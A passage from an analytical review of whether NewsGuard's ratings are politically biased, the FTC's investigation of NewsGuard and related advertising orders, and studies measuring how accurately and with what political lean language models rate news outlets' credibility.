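The best evidence on the missing premise comes from Lühring and colleagues, who analysed NewsGuard's ratings of more than 11,000 sources in nine countries (the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany, Austria, Italy, Australia and New Zealand). The Complexity Science Hub (2025), the Vienna institute where Lühring works, said the analysis found "no evidence" for the allegation that NewsGuard is biased against conservative outlets.

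The researchers first checked whether NewsGuard's selection of sites could make the right look bad, by including every disreputable right-wing site and overlooking those on the left. NewsGuard chooses most sites by their web traffic. When the researchers searched by hand for missing sites in the United States, Britain and Germany, they found almost none with substantial traffic. The missing sites did not lean systematically to either side.

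They also found that American sources, especially right-leaning ones, score lower than sources from other countries. Lühring attributes this to the many right-wing sites in the United States that don't follow professional editorial practices. Small, strongly partisan sites tend to lack both editorial standards and transparency measures, so they lose points on both. A general bias against the right should lower right-leaning scores in every country, so the difference between countries is evidence against such a bias, but NewsGuard could still be biased against the American right in particular.

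The evidence on selection is convincing, but the evidence on the ratings is weaker. Lühring says these sites' trustworthiness is "objectively lower" by NewsGuard's criteria. That is true if the sites fail the criteria, but NewsGuard's verdicts can't establish this, because they are what the critics dispute. Someone else would have to check the sites' corrections pages, sourcing and ownership statements without knowing NewsGuard's verdicts. The study also found that scores had been consistent since 2022, but this doesn't rule out a consistent bias.

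The researchers cite Lin and colleagues' comparison, which found that NewsGuard's ratings correlate with other expert ratings. This support is not fully independent, because Jana Lasser worked on both studies. The correlation would also be just as high if all the raters leaned the same way. The researchers' own study makes it much less likely that NewsGuard's choice of sites explains the gap, and it gives a plausible account of the rest. It does not test whether NewsGuard would give a left-leaning and a right-leaning site the same score for the same practices.

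### The FTC's demand and the Omnicom order

The dispute over bias has also reached the courts. In November 2024 Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, wrote on X that NewsGuard and the Global Disinformation Index had "led collusive ad-boycotts" to censor conservative and independent media. President Trump made Ferguson chairman of the FTC in January 2025.

On 20 May 2025 the FTC sent NewsGuard a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena. Its 31 items covered NewsGuard's ratings, methods, customers and finances since 2018. NewsGuard produced about 41,000 pages but resisted naming its customers.

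Ferguson gave the FTC's reasons in a March 2026 ruling, *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*. The agency was investigating whether advertisers and advertising agencies had agreed to place advertisements using shared lists of unsuitable publishers. Competitors that agree to avoid a site may be breaking antitrust law, but an advertiser that avoids it on its own raises no such issue. Ferguson adds that NewsGuard was one of 17 recipients of demands, and that a similar demand to the Global Disinformation Index had 29 items.

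Meanwhile, the FTC was reviewing Omnicom's $13.5 billion purchase of Interpublic, a rival advertising company. In June 2025 the agency proposed to allow the purchase if Omnicom agreed not to direct advertising based on publishers' political or ideological viewpoints. Newsmax complained that Omnicom could still use NewsGuard under this wording, and sent the FTC a 14-page letter that named NewsGuard more than a dozen times.

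The FTC's final order of September 2025 defines "political or ideological viewpoints" to include views on whether news reports are true and whether a publisher keeps to "journalistic standards or ethics". Read literally, this definition makes a factuality rating a political viewpoint, even if the analyst has only found that a site invented a quotation, and whatever the site's politics. Omnicom may still act on such judgements if an individual advertiser expressly tells it to (FTC, 2025).

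Ferguson defends the order by arguing that a larger Omnicom would make boycotts easier to organise. He notes that the order applies to every rating service and doesn't name NewsGuard. NewsGuard replies that the only public comments supporting the wider wording came from Newsmax and groups it funds. But Ferguson also cites a comment from GB News, a British broadcaster, so NewsGuard's account may be incomplete.

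### The lawsuit and the agency settlements

NewsGuard sued the FTC and Ferguson on 6 February 2026. It argues mainly that the First Amendment protects its ratings as journalistic opinion, so the government may not punish it for them even if they are biased. It says its legal costs approached 30 percent of its revenue from advertising clients and that a long-standing client left after the Omnicom order. It also says its share of the relevant market, below 0.1 percent, is too small to justify an antitrust inquiry. As evidence of motive, it cites Ferguson's remark in April 2025 that regulators "can cost you a lot of money" and that companies therefore find it easiest to do what regulators say.

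The following month Ferguson rejected NewsGuard's separate request that the FTC cancel the demand. He decided alone because the only other commissioner had recused himself. He argued that his public statements described enforcement priorities, that legal costs are normal in any investigation, and that FTC staff had already declared 26 of the 31 items satisfied. He also argued that the Omnicom order can't have caused the demand because it came later. That is true, but NewsGuard had cited the order as evidence of the FTC's motive, and later conduct can be evidence of that. Ferguson's point about the 17 recipients is stronger, though less so if the FTC chose several of them for similar speech. Another judge had already blocked a demand to one of them, the left-leaning watchdog Media Matters, as MediaPost's *FTC Withdraws Demand For Information From NewsGuard* recounts. The FTC appealed that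 ruling.

On 15 April 2026, the FTC and eight states sued three other large advertising agencies, Dentsu, Publicis and WPP's media business, in Texas, according to the FTC's *Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction as to GroupM Worldwide LLC*. The FTC alleged that the three, along with Omnicom and Interpublic, had used trade associations since 2018 to set a common "Brand Safety Floor" against misinformation instead of competing on how they screened sites. The three settled on terms much like Omnicom's. Havas, another agency, later agreed to a similar proposed order, according to the FTC.

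The FTC dropped its demand to NewsGuard on 16 April, saying that because of the settlements it no longer needed the records. U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* reports that NewsGuard then told the court the settlements had made its position worse, since more agencies now faced restrictions on using its ratings. Judge Dabney Friedrich still refused to block the FTC's actions while the case continued, because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm. NewsGuard appealed immediately, and it can also renew its request.

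A court could resolve these claims without deciding whether the ratings are fair. Agencies could organise an illegal boycott around a perfectly accurate list under the FTC's theory, while NewsGuard's theory protects even a biased list as speech. A victory for either side would therefore be poor evidence about the 25-point gap.

A panel of the federal appeals court in Washington heard the appeal on 6 October 2026. The judges questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about what harm the investigation and the merger order had caused, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. They do not appear to have ruled by early December, and the Omnicom condition remains in force.

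## Nine models rating 7,523 news sites by name

A language model can rate a news site without visiting it, by drawing on what its training data contained about the site. *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) measured how closely these ratings match experts' ratings. The final version (February 2025) tests nine models from 2024: four from OpenAI (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4 and o1-mini), three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro.

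Each model received only a web address and instructions to rate the site's credibility from 0 to 1 with a short explanation, or to answer −1 if it had no knowledge of the site. Every model rated reuters.com 0.9 or higher and mentioned the agency's reputation. The prompt didn't define credibility, so a rating could reflect accuracy, fame or anything else people associate with the word.

The reference rating was the combined score that Lin and colleagues built from six expert rating sets. Their list includes sites that are no longer active, so Yang and Menczer kept only the 7,523 that appeared in a 2022 ranking of the world's 5.5 million most popular websites.

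### Refusals and mistaken identity

Larger models more often declined to rate a site than smaller ones from the same company, and all models declined more often when a site was obscure. Only 3,077 sites, or 41 percent, got a rating from all nine.

The Llama models rated more sites than the others, but a model can rate a site it can't correctly identify. Yang and Menczer read every model's answers for 200 randomly chosen sites and counted clear errors, in which a model described the wrong organisation or rated a site after failing to identify it. Smaller models generally made more of these errors than larger ones from the same company. o1-mini, a small model that OpenAI designed for step-by-step reasoning, made the most.

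The site aldf.com belongs to the American Lyme Disease Foundation. None of the nine models identified it:

| Organisation named in the answer | Models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Animal Legal Defense Fund (aldf.org) | GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B, 70B and 405B | 0.8 |
| Animal Legal Defense Fund (aldf.org) | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.0 |
| American Lebanese Democratic Federation | o1-mini | 0.7 |
| None (declined) | GPT-4o, GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Flash | – |

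The largest Llama model made the same mistake as the smallest. The score alone wouldn't reveal the mistake, because 0.8 is a plausible rating for a medical foundation. If experts had also given the site 0.8, the wrong answer would have counted as a success.

Models can also fail to recognise a famous outlet under an unfamiliar name. For *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) had models choose between pairs of news sources. GPT-4.1-Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80 percent of the time under its full name, but 53 percent under its X handle, @apfactcheck. Khan and colleagues worry more that an impersonator could use a similar-looking name to borrow a trusted outlet's reputation.

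### How close the ratings came to the experts'

On the 3,077 sites that all nine models rated, the models' ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.79 with one another but only 0.50 with the experts' ratings. The correlation with experts varied little between models. GPT-3.5, an older model that Yang and Menczer tested for comparison, also reached 0.50, so several generations of improvement on other tasks had not visibly improved the ratings. The models were also not clearly more accurate on popular sites.

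The models' correlation of 0.50 is within the range of agreement among human experts, though in its lower half. Rank correlations between pairs of expert sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.90. The models were well below the agreement between the two best-known sets, NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check, which have a Pearson correlation of 0.81. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* cites this figure to justify relying on Media Bias/Fact Check.

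The comparison has some flaws that favour the models and others that favour the experts. The expert sets probably overlap mostly on better-known sites, which makes the models look worse. But the models are compared with a combination of several sets, which should be less noisy than any one set, and this makes them look better. For an obscure site, however, the combined score may come from a single real rating and a good deal of software estimation. A fairer test would apply Calderon and colleagues' procedure to the rating sets, setting aside one of the six at a time.

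### Are nine agreeing models nine witnesses?

If nine models from three companies all rate a site highly, their agreement does not amount to nine independent confirmations of its quality, because the models may have learned about the site from the same sources.

Suppose the expert ratings are correct and the models' errors are unrelated. Two models that each correlate with the experts at 0.50 would then correlate with each other at 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25. The actual figure is 0.79. A partial correlation shows how much of this remains after removing what the experts' ratings explain:

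(0.79 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.72

So most of the agreement between models is unrelated to the experts' ratings, which limits the gain from consulting more models. Given the actual correlations, the average of nine models' ratings would correlate with the experts' at only about 0.55, barely better than one model's ratings. If the models' errors were unrelated, the figure would be about 0.87.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applies a formula to panels of model judges that gives a similar result here. The formula divides the number of judges by 1 plus the number of other judges times the correlation between the judges' errors. For these nine models, that is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.72), or about 1.3 independent judges.

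Shared training data is the most likely cause. Yang and Menczer suggest that the models summarise descriptions of outlets from their training data, and much of that text would be the same for all three companies. Khan and colleagues offer the same explanation for the strongly correlated source preferences they found among models from six providers. Models from all three companies also made the same mistake about aldf.com, which fits this explanation.

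Models also share errors on other tasks. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they agreed more often if they were more accurate models.

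The figure of 0.72, though, treats the expert ratings as exactly right, when they are noisy. Perhaps the models agree with one another because they all pick up real differences in quality that the experts missed. The next table shows how much this could explain, assuming that sites have a true quality and that the models' errors are unrelated to the experts'.

| Experts' correlation with true quality | Each model's correlation with true quality | Partial correlation between two models |
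|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.00 |

Moderate noise in the expert ratings changes little. True quality could explain all of the agreement only if each model were far more accurate than six expert sets combined, which is hard to believe of a model that is given only a web address. The models were probably also trained on some of the expert ratings. If they reproduce the experts' mistakes, their correlation with true quality is lower than the table shows.

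### The leftward lean and the party roles

Yang and Menczer looked for political bias using 2,683 sites that earlier researchers had scored by the politics of their audience. Those researchers matched Twitter accounts with US voter registration records and gave each site a score from −1 (only Democrats share it) to +1 (only Republicans do). Yang and Menczer called sites below zero left-leaning and those above zero right-leaning.

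They then subtracted the expert rating from the model's rating. If experts give a site 0.70 and a model gives it 0.75, the difference is +0.05. On this measure, a model leans left if its differences are higher for left-leaning sites than for right-leaning ones. This is better than comparing average scores, as NewsGuard's critics did, because it accounts for the higher ratings that experts give to left-leaning sites in this sample.

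Seven of the nine models, all except GPT-4 and o1-mini, showed a statistically significant lean to the left, although the paper's abstract attributes the lean to all nine. The reported statistics show how confident one can be that a lean exists, but not how large it is. With so many sites, even a small lean could be statistically significant.

"Bias" here means the difference between a model's ratings and the experts' ratings, so any bias in the experts' ratings affects the measure. If the experts rated every right-leaning site 0.1 too low, a model that copied them would count as unbiased and a fair model would appear to favour the right. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, is more careful and treats agreement with Media Bias/Fact Check as alignment with one professional standard.

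The measure also assumes that models and experts use the scale the same way. Suppose the experts' average is 0.70 for left-leaning sites and 0.50 for right-leaning ones. A model that ignored politics but spread its scores more widely might give averages of 0.75 and 0.45. Its differences from the experts would be +0.05 and −0.05, so it would appear to lean left. A model that kept its scores closer to the middle would appear to lean right.

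Yang and Menczer also gave the models party roles by adding a line such as "You identify as a Republican on the US political spectrum." All nine models leaned right in the Republican role, and all but o1-mini leaned left in the Democratic role. In the Independent role, five models showed no significant lean, and four leaned left, but less than in the Democratic role. One added sentence could therefore reverse a model's lean, which matters for any chatbot that adapts to its user's politics.

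Every model also agreed more closely with the experts in the Independent role than in its default setting. Averaging the ratings from different roles was usually more accurate than using either party role alone, but hardly better than using the Independent role. Yang and Menczer had hoped averaging would help more, because an earlier experiment found that the combined ratings of ordinary people from both sides correlated strongly with those of experts. But different people know different things, while one model has the same knowledge in all three roles, so averaging its ratings can do little more than cancel the slant that the roles introduced.

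### Experts, Democrats and Republicans as references

If a model's bias is its distance from a reference, the choice of reference matters a great deal. Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026), in *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, compared models with experts and with people from different political camps. They asked three open models (Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B and GPT-oss-120b) about 27 American and 20 German outlets, in English and German, and averaged the answers. They used Media Bias/Fact Check as the expert reference and surveys for the public's views.

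The models matched the experts far better than in Yang and Menczer's test. On factual reporting, rank correlations were 0.80 to 0.84 for American outlets and 0.86 to 0.93 for German ones. But the outlets were well known, and the models were given each one's name and country and used Media Bias/Fact Check's own scale. Their training data may also have included the experts' ratings. GPT-oss named Media Bias/Fact Check or AllSides, another rating organisation, in 1.8 percent of its explanations, and Llama did so occasionally. Mixtral never did, but a model can learn a rating without citing it.

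The correlations with the American public's trust in the same outlets were much lower:

| | Media Bias/Fact Check | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.08 | −0.04 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.81 | 0.36 | −0.05 | −0.24 |
| GPT-oss | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| Media Bias/Fact Check | – | 0.72 | 0.77 | −0.47 |

The bottom row gives the correlations between the experts and each camp. A model that copied Media Bias/Fact Check perfectly would correlate at 0.72 with Democrats and −0.47 with Republicans, so it would look strongly left-wing if judged against the public. Wenzel Neves and colleagues therefore suggest that the models' apparent leftward lean may come from their closeness to the experts. This explanation is plausible for this test, but it can't account for the lean that Yang and Menczer found, because they had already subtracted the experts'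 ratings. It also doesn't settle whether the experts or the Republicans are right about the outlets.

Mixtral's ratings correlate with Media Bias/Fact Check at 0.84 but with Independents at only 0.08, and these figures seem inconsistent. Since Media Bias/Fact Check and Independents correlate with each other at 0.77, any single set of ratings that correlates with the first at 0.84 must correlate with the second at 0.3 or more. The discrepancy is probably because the models rated each outlet separately on each scale, once for factual reporting and again for trustworthiness as the survey defined it. If so, changing the question changed how the models ranked the outlets, and neither ranking is simply "the model's opinion". An error in the calculations is also possible.

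People agreed much more about slant than about trust. Media Bias/Fact Check's left-to-right ratings of American outlets correlated at 0.86 with Democrats' ratings and at 0.75 with Republicans'. In Germany, even people who reject the mainstream media agreed with the experts about slant (a correlation of 0.89), but not about quality (−0.08). People can agree on the order of outlets from left to right and still disagree about where the centre is.

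The models' ratings were also more spread out than the experts'. Such a spread could make Yang and Menczer's measure show a leftward lean even without any political preference. These models differ from the ones Yang and Menczer tested, so this explanation is only possible, but it could be tested on the original data.

### The Bangladesh audit

In *Evaluating Credibility and Political Bias in LLMs for News Outlets in Bangladesh*, Prama and Islam (2025) repeated the test on Bangladesh's 20 most popular outlets, using nine models that were mostly the same as Yang and Menczer's. The results look similar. The average correlation was 0.72 between models and 0.45 with the human ratings, which gives a partial correlation between models of about 0.65 after controlling for the human ratings.

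The human ratings are a weak reference, though. They came from 32 people in journalism and media studies, mostly aged 18 to 29, whom the paper calls experts. Two outlets got a perfect average of 1.0, probably because few respondents knew them well enough to rate them. All 20 averages fell between 0.60 and 1.00, and a range that narrow tends to lower correlations. With only 20 outlets, a correlation of 0.45 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0 to 0.74, so the paper must be wrong that every correlation is significant at the 0.001 level.

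Prama and Islam also report that six of the models favoured the Awami League, one of the country's two main parties, and that outlets linked to it received about 1.5 times the credibility scores of those linked to its rival, the Bangladesh Nationalist Party. But the respondents labelled 19 of the 20 outlets independent and the other one Awami League, which left no Nationalist outlet to compare. The party groups must therefore come from the models' own labels, which differed from the respondents' for up to 80 percent of outlets. The audit thus found that models gave lower scores to outlets that the same models associated with the Nationalists. That may reflect a political bias, or the models may be guessing both credibility and party ties from the same limited text.

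### Newer models and web search

Two tests with later models suggest that rating sites by name has not become much more accurate. *CrediBench* (Kondrup, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-5-mini the names of sites from Lin and colleagues' list and compared its ratings with the same combined expert score. The model's average error was 0.162, compared with 0.167 for giving every site the average expert score.

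A correlation of 0.50 with the expert ratings would produce roughly this result, and a model with that correlation would still rank sites much better than chance. If its ratings have the same average and spread as the experts', the variance of its errors is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.50 = 1 times the variance of the expert ratings. Giving every site the average rating produces exactly the same error variance but can't rank the sites at all. Kondrup and colleagues don't report a rank correlation, so the comparison with the models of 2024 is only approximate.

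Web search reduced refusals from 19 to 6 percent of sites, but lowered the average error against expert ratings only to 0.158. Some of the remaining error may come from the model using the rating scale differently from the experts, and showing it a few dozen expert ratings as examples might remove that part. The test used a small model, and a larger one might make better use of the search results.

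The other test, in *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, used GPT-5.5, a larger model. GPT-5.5 sorted 60 sites into low, medium and high credibility from its own knowledge and matched Media Bias/Fact Check 55.7 percent of the time. Each level contained 20 sites, so chance would give 33.3 percent, and kappa is about 0.34. The sample was deliberately hard. Half of the sites were new, so a model could have learned little about their reputation.

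## How models reach a verdict on a news outlet

A model that sees only an outlet's address has to rely on what it learned in training. If it also reads the outlet's pages, it could either judge the content or recognise the outlet and repeat its reputation. Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, tried to find out which it does.

### Verdicts from 2,286 homepages

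Loru and colleagues downloaded the homepages of English-language outlets that NewsGuard had rated and stripped out the code and menus, leaving mostly headlines and descriptions. Six models (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Mistral Large 2, DeepSeek V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.1 405B) then classified each outlet as reliable or unreliable. The prompt didn't define either word. All six models gave usable answers for 2,286 outlets, of which NewsGuard rates 1,188 as reliable and 1,098 as unreliable.

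The models caught 85 to 97 percent of the unreliable outlets. They were less accurate on the reliable ones, of which GPT-4o mini rejected 32 percent and Llama 4 Maverick 35 percent. These false alarms would matter more where most outlets are reliable. Suppose a news app carries 900 reliable outlets and 100 unreliable ones. A model that caught 97 percent of the unreliable outlets and rejected 35 percent of the reliable ones would flag 412 outlets, 315 of them wrongly.

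The researchers also compared the models with Media Bias/Fact Check on 916 of the outlets. The models often matched more than 90 percent of its "low" and "high" credibility ratings. They disagreed with one another mainly about "medium" outlets. GPT-4o mini called 75 percent of these unreliable and Llama 4 Maverick 77 percent, while Gemini split them more evenly. The models had to choose between "reliable" and "unreliable", and neither is clearly wrong for a medium outlet. GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick may have a stricter cut-off than NewsGuard, which would also explain many of their false alarms.

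Among the outlets that NewsGuard rates as reliable, the models rejected right-leaning ones more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. Loru and colleagues suggest that extremist rhetoric and misinformation often occur together in training data, so a model may wrongly reject sound right-leaning journalism that uses some of the same language. They don't think the pattern shows a partisan preference.

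A strict cut-off could also produce part of the gap. NewsGuard's "reliable" category runs from 60 to 100 points, and right-leaning American sites tend to score lower than others. If the right-leaning sites in that category cluster near 60, a model that accepts only outlets above about 75 will reject a larger share of them than of other reliable sites, even if slant has no effect on its verdicts. Comparing left- and right-leaning outlets with the same NewsGuard score would help separate the two explanations.

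These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated the whole comparison with newer reasoning models. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, but on single articles rather than whole outlets.

### The keywords models gave as reasons

Each model also listed keywords that explained its verdict, terms from the homepage that had influenced it, and words that summarised the page. The summaries were similar for reliable and unreliable outlets, which suggests that both cover similar topics. The explanations differed more, with models associating reliable outlets with transparency and factual reporting, and unreliable ones with "misinformation", "conspiracy" and "bias". Among the terms from the homepage, "local news" often went with a favourable verdict, and "trump", "biden" and "deep state" with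 an unfavourable one.

A model that gives "misinformation" as a reason is mostly restating its verdict. The terms it lists from the homepage are more informative. A politician's name, for example, isn't evidence of whether a story is accurate, so listing one suggests the model may have judged the outlet on something else. But a model can list a term that had no effect on its verdict. It may have recognised the outlet first and picked out suitable words afterwards.

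The reasons a model gives for its rating can be worth little, as two examples in *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* show. Llama 3.3 rated the site gooddaytemple.com low, as Media Bias/Fact Check does, but only because it had no information about the site. Gemma 3 rated it medium and falsely described it as a charity in Temple City, California, with a four-star rating from a charity evaluator.

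Loru and colleagues also report that right-leaning keywords appeared almost exclusively with unreliable outlets. They scored each keyword's political leaning by averaging the political labels the models gave to the outlets it described. If a model labels most unreliable outlets as right-leaning, even "misinformation" counts as a right-leaning keyword. The pattern therefore adds little to the verdicts themselves.

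### The address alone and the full page

The researchers then gave two of the models only the outlets' addresses. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.78, compared with 0.86 when it had the homepage, and GPT-4o mini scored 0.77, compared with 0.79. The measure is F1, which combines precision (the share of outlets given a label that deserve it) with recall (the share of outlets deserving the label that get it):

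F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Calling every outlet in this sample reliable would give a precision of 0.52 and a recall of 1, for a baseline F1 of 0.68 on the "reliable" label. If the published scores are for that label, Gemini scored 0.10 above this baseline with the address and gained another 0.08 with the homepage. The homepage helped Gemini a good deal but hardly helped GPT-4o mini.

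Even GPT-4o mini's similar scores don't prove that it ignored the page, because it could have been right about different outlets each time. The homepage also usually contains the outlet's name, so the model could rely on reputation in both versions of the test. A better test would keep the text but change or remove the name.

### Model agents and lay people

A further experiment compared how Gemini 2.0 Flash and 50 Italian speakers with no training in assessing credibility judged 27 Italian outlets. Both the model and the people chose five of six criteria and ranked them, looked at an outlet's homepage and up to two articles, scored the outlet on each chosen criterion and gave a verdict. For the model, separate agents (copies of the model with one task each) handled the different steps.

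Nearly all the people and agents ranked factual accuracy first. The agents consistently put transparency about ownership in their top three, while people often put it last. People gave more weight to professional writing and to whether the language was manipulative.

The agents identified every unreliable outlet, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because they also rated unreliable 77 percent of the outlets that people had rated reliable. The people's ratings were a poor standard too, since they had almost no relation to NewsGuard's. The experiment therefore shows that the agents differed from untrained people, but not whether they differed from experts. On ownership, the agents were closer to NewsGuard, which includes it among its criteria.

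Loru and colleagues suggest that people put accuracy first because they had thought about it, while the agents did so because of patterns learned in training. That may be true, but the experiment recorded the same choice from both and can't show that their reasons differed.

### The case that models only simulate judgement

Loru and colleagues conclude that models may match experts through word associations and prior knowledge of outlets, without applying standards to the evidence. They warn of "epistemia", an illusion of knowledge that arises when plausibility replaces verification. Their preprint, *Decoding AI Judgment* (2025), stated as fact that associations "replace contextual reasoning". The published version is more cautious, which fits the evidence better.

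Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, make a more general argument:

1. A language model generates text by repeatedly choosing a likely next word.
2. Nothing in that process distinguishes a true continuation from a false one.
3. Larger models estimate more accurately which words are likely, and search tools supply documents, but neither changes the process.
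4. So a model that matches human verdicts is still not judging anything, and improvements make it "more convincing rather than more knowing".

The second step is the weak one, because a model that learns to predict text may learn to treat well-supported and badly supported claims differently, since people write about them differently. Whether it does has to be tested. If a model's verdict changes when the evidence in an article changes, and stays the same when only irrelevant details change, the model does much of what people want from a judge, regardless of how it produces its words.

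For a famous outlet that hasn't changed, it makes little practical difference whether a model recalls the outlet's reputation or judges its content. Recalling that Reuters is reliable is quick and gives the right answer. The difference matters when an outlet's reputation doesn't match its content. If a newspaper's new owner dismisses its fact-checkers, a model trained before the sale will still recall the old reputation. A new outlet has no reputation to recall, and a site that imitates a reliable newspaper may benefit from that newspaper's reputation. Tests on established outlets contain few cases like these, so close agreement with experts on those tests doesn't show how a model would handle such cases.

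### The same text under another name

Khan and colleagues tested whether outlets' names affect which news articles models choose. For each of 3,855 news events, a model had to pick one of three real articles, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Showing the outlets' names substantially changed the choices of several models. When the researchers swapped the names, these models still tended to pick articles labelled as coming from left-leaning or centrist outlets, even if the text came from a right-leaning one. Telling the models not to favour any source did little to reduce the preference and sometimes strengthened it. Smaller models generally had weaker preferences.

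*Brand-as-Memory* ran a similar test with screenshots. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that reads images and text, saw identical articles under different mastheads and answered whether this was "a credible, trustworthy news source". The probability of a "yes" was over 99 percent under the New York Times masthead and about 1 percent under the National Enquirer's. The question was about the source, so the masthead was relevant to the answer. In a second test, the quality of the articles also varied. The masthead had about 1.8 times as much influence as the content, and the model still tended to answer "yes" when a badly sourced article appeared under a respected masthead.

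The researchers also copied the model's internal activity from a run with the Daily Mail masthead into a run with the National Enquirer's. This began to affect the verdict only about two-thirds of the way through the network. When they adjusted the activity linked to credibility there, the masthead's power to override the content fell by 41 percent. This is better evidence of how a model reaches its verdict than keywords are, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and saw the verdict change. However, it comes from small models and only eight outlets. The researchers also think most of the model's trust in well-known outlets is warranted.

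An outlet's name is at least some evidence of quality. An author's nationality is much weaker evidence that an argument is sound, yet it also affected models' ratings in *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025). Four models (o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) each wrote 50 statements on each of 24 contested topics, 4,800 in all. Every model then rated its agreement with every statement under ten conditions, which produced 192,000 ratings. One condition named no author, and the others attributed the text to a person, to someone from France, China or the United States, or to a language model.

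Average agreement was above 90 percent for every pair of models when no author was named. Attributing the text to "a person from China" lowered agreement. DeepSeek Reasoner had the largest overall drop, about 6 percentage points. The drops were bigger on international politics, at 24 points for DeepSeek Reasoner, 14 for Grok 2 and 3 for o3-mini. Mistral's drop of 5 points was not statistically significant. Step-by-step reasoning evidently doesn't remove the effect by itself, since DeepSeek Reasoner and o3-mini are both reasoning models.

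DeepSeek Reasoner rated its agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85 percent when the author was described as "a person" and 0 percent when the author was "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle. The model seems to have penalised the mismatch between the opinion and the author's nationality. Germani and Spitale call the overall pattern an anti-Chinese bias, but on the war in Gaza, the model's agreement rose by about 1 point when the author was Chinese.

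According to the University of Zurich's press release, *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, agreement between models sometimes disappears completely once a source is named. That description fits extreme cases like the Taiwan statement much better than it fits the averages. The ratings also measured agreement with opinions, not factuality. Still, the text was identical each time, so the label must have caused the systematic differences.

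Germani and Spitale recommend asking a model the same question with and without the source, according to the science news service idw. They also suggest a scoring guide that covers evidence, logic, clarity and counter-arguments, to focus the model on the content.

### Prompting with fact-checkers' criteria

Mujahid and colleagues tried more detailed criteria for rating outlets, using Media Bias/Fact Check's definitions of left- and right-wing positions in 16 policy areas, such as taxes, immigration and gun rights. They gave GPT-3.5 these definitions and asked where each outlet stood in each area and why. They then trained a smaller language model, BERT, on the answers to predict whether Media Bias/Fact Check rated each outlet left, centre or right overall.

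| Method | Accuracy on slant |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, asked directly | 63.6% |
| Llama 3 70B, asked directly | 87.4% |
| GPT-3.5's answers to the researchers' own questions, then BERT | 88.1% |
| GPT-3.5's answers using Media Bias/Fact Check's definitions, then BERT | 93.5% |

The gain over asking GPT-3.5 directly was 30 points, but the fact-checkers' definitions accounted for only about 5 of them. With three other trained classifiers, the definitions added 1 to 2 points. Most of the gain came from asking many questions and training a classifier on Media Bias/Fact Check's own ratings to combine the answers.

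For factuality, the researchers used their own questions rather than fact-checkers' criteria. Accuracy was 51 percent when they asked GPT-3.5 to rate outlets directly and 81 percent when they used their questions. Rating every outlet "high" would have been 57 percent accurate.

The method makes the model's recall more systematic, but GPT-3.5 never reads the outlet. The slant prompt tells it to treat its training data as evidence. The predictions were less accurate for obscure outlets and for those outside the United States. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* applied an adapted version of the method to 300 outlets, and most of the factuality errors were among the 30 newest.

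### Reading articles without the outlet's name

The same paper tests a method that relies much less on reputation. Llama 3.3 receives an outlet's articles without the outlet's name, checks each one against Google search results, and looks for political bias, propaganda and misleading headlines. Articles from the latest year get a weight of 1, those from the year before get 1/2, and those from the year before that get 1/3. A decision tree, a simple set of learned yes-or-no rules, turns the results into a rating of low, medium or high credibility.

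The method matched Media Bias/Fact Check on 92 percent of the 60 outlets that GPT-5.5 had rated from its own knowledge, compared with GPT-5.5's 56 percent. These outlets' articles all appeared after Llama 3.3's release. The comparison is not quite fair, since the decision tree had learned from Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings of the other 240 outlets and GPT-5.5 had seen no examples. But the result shows that articles can reveal a lot about an outlet even when a model can't recall its reputation. Giving more weight to recent articles raised accuracy across all 300 outlets from 83 to 88 percent, which suggests that the method can pick up some changes in an outlet's quality.

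Judging an outlet by its articles can also mislead when there are few of them. The dataset's only Fox News article was neutral and accurate, so the method rated Fox News as highly credible, whereas Media Bias/Fact Check rates its credibility as low. Every misrated outlet that the researchers examined had fewer than eight articles. For someone who has read only one article, it makes sense to consider the outlet's reputation.

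### People rely on reputation as well

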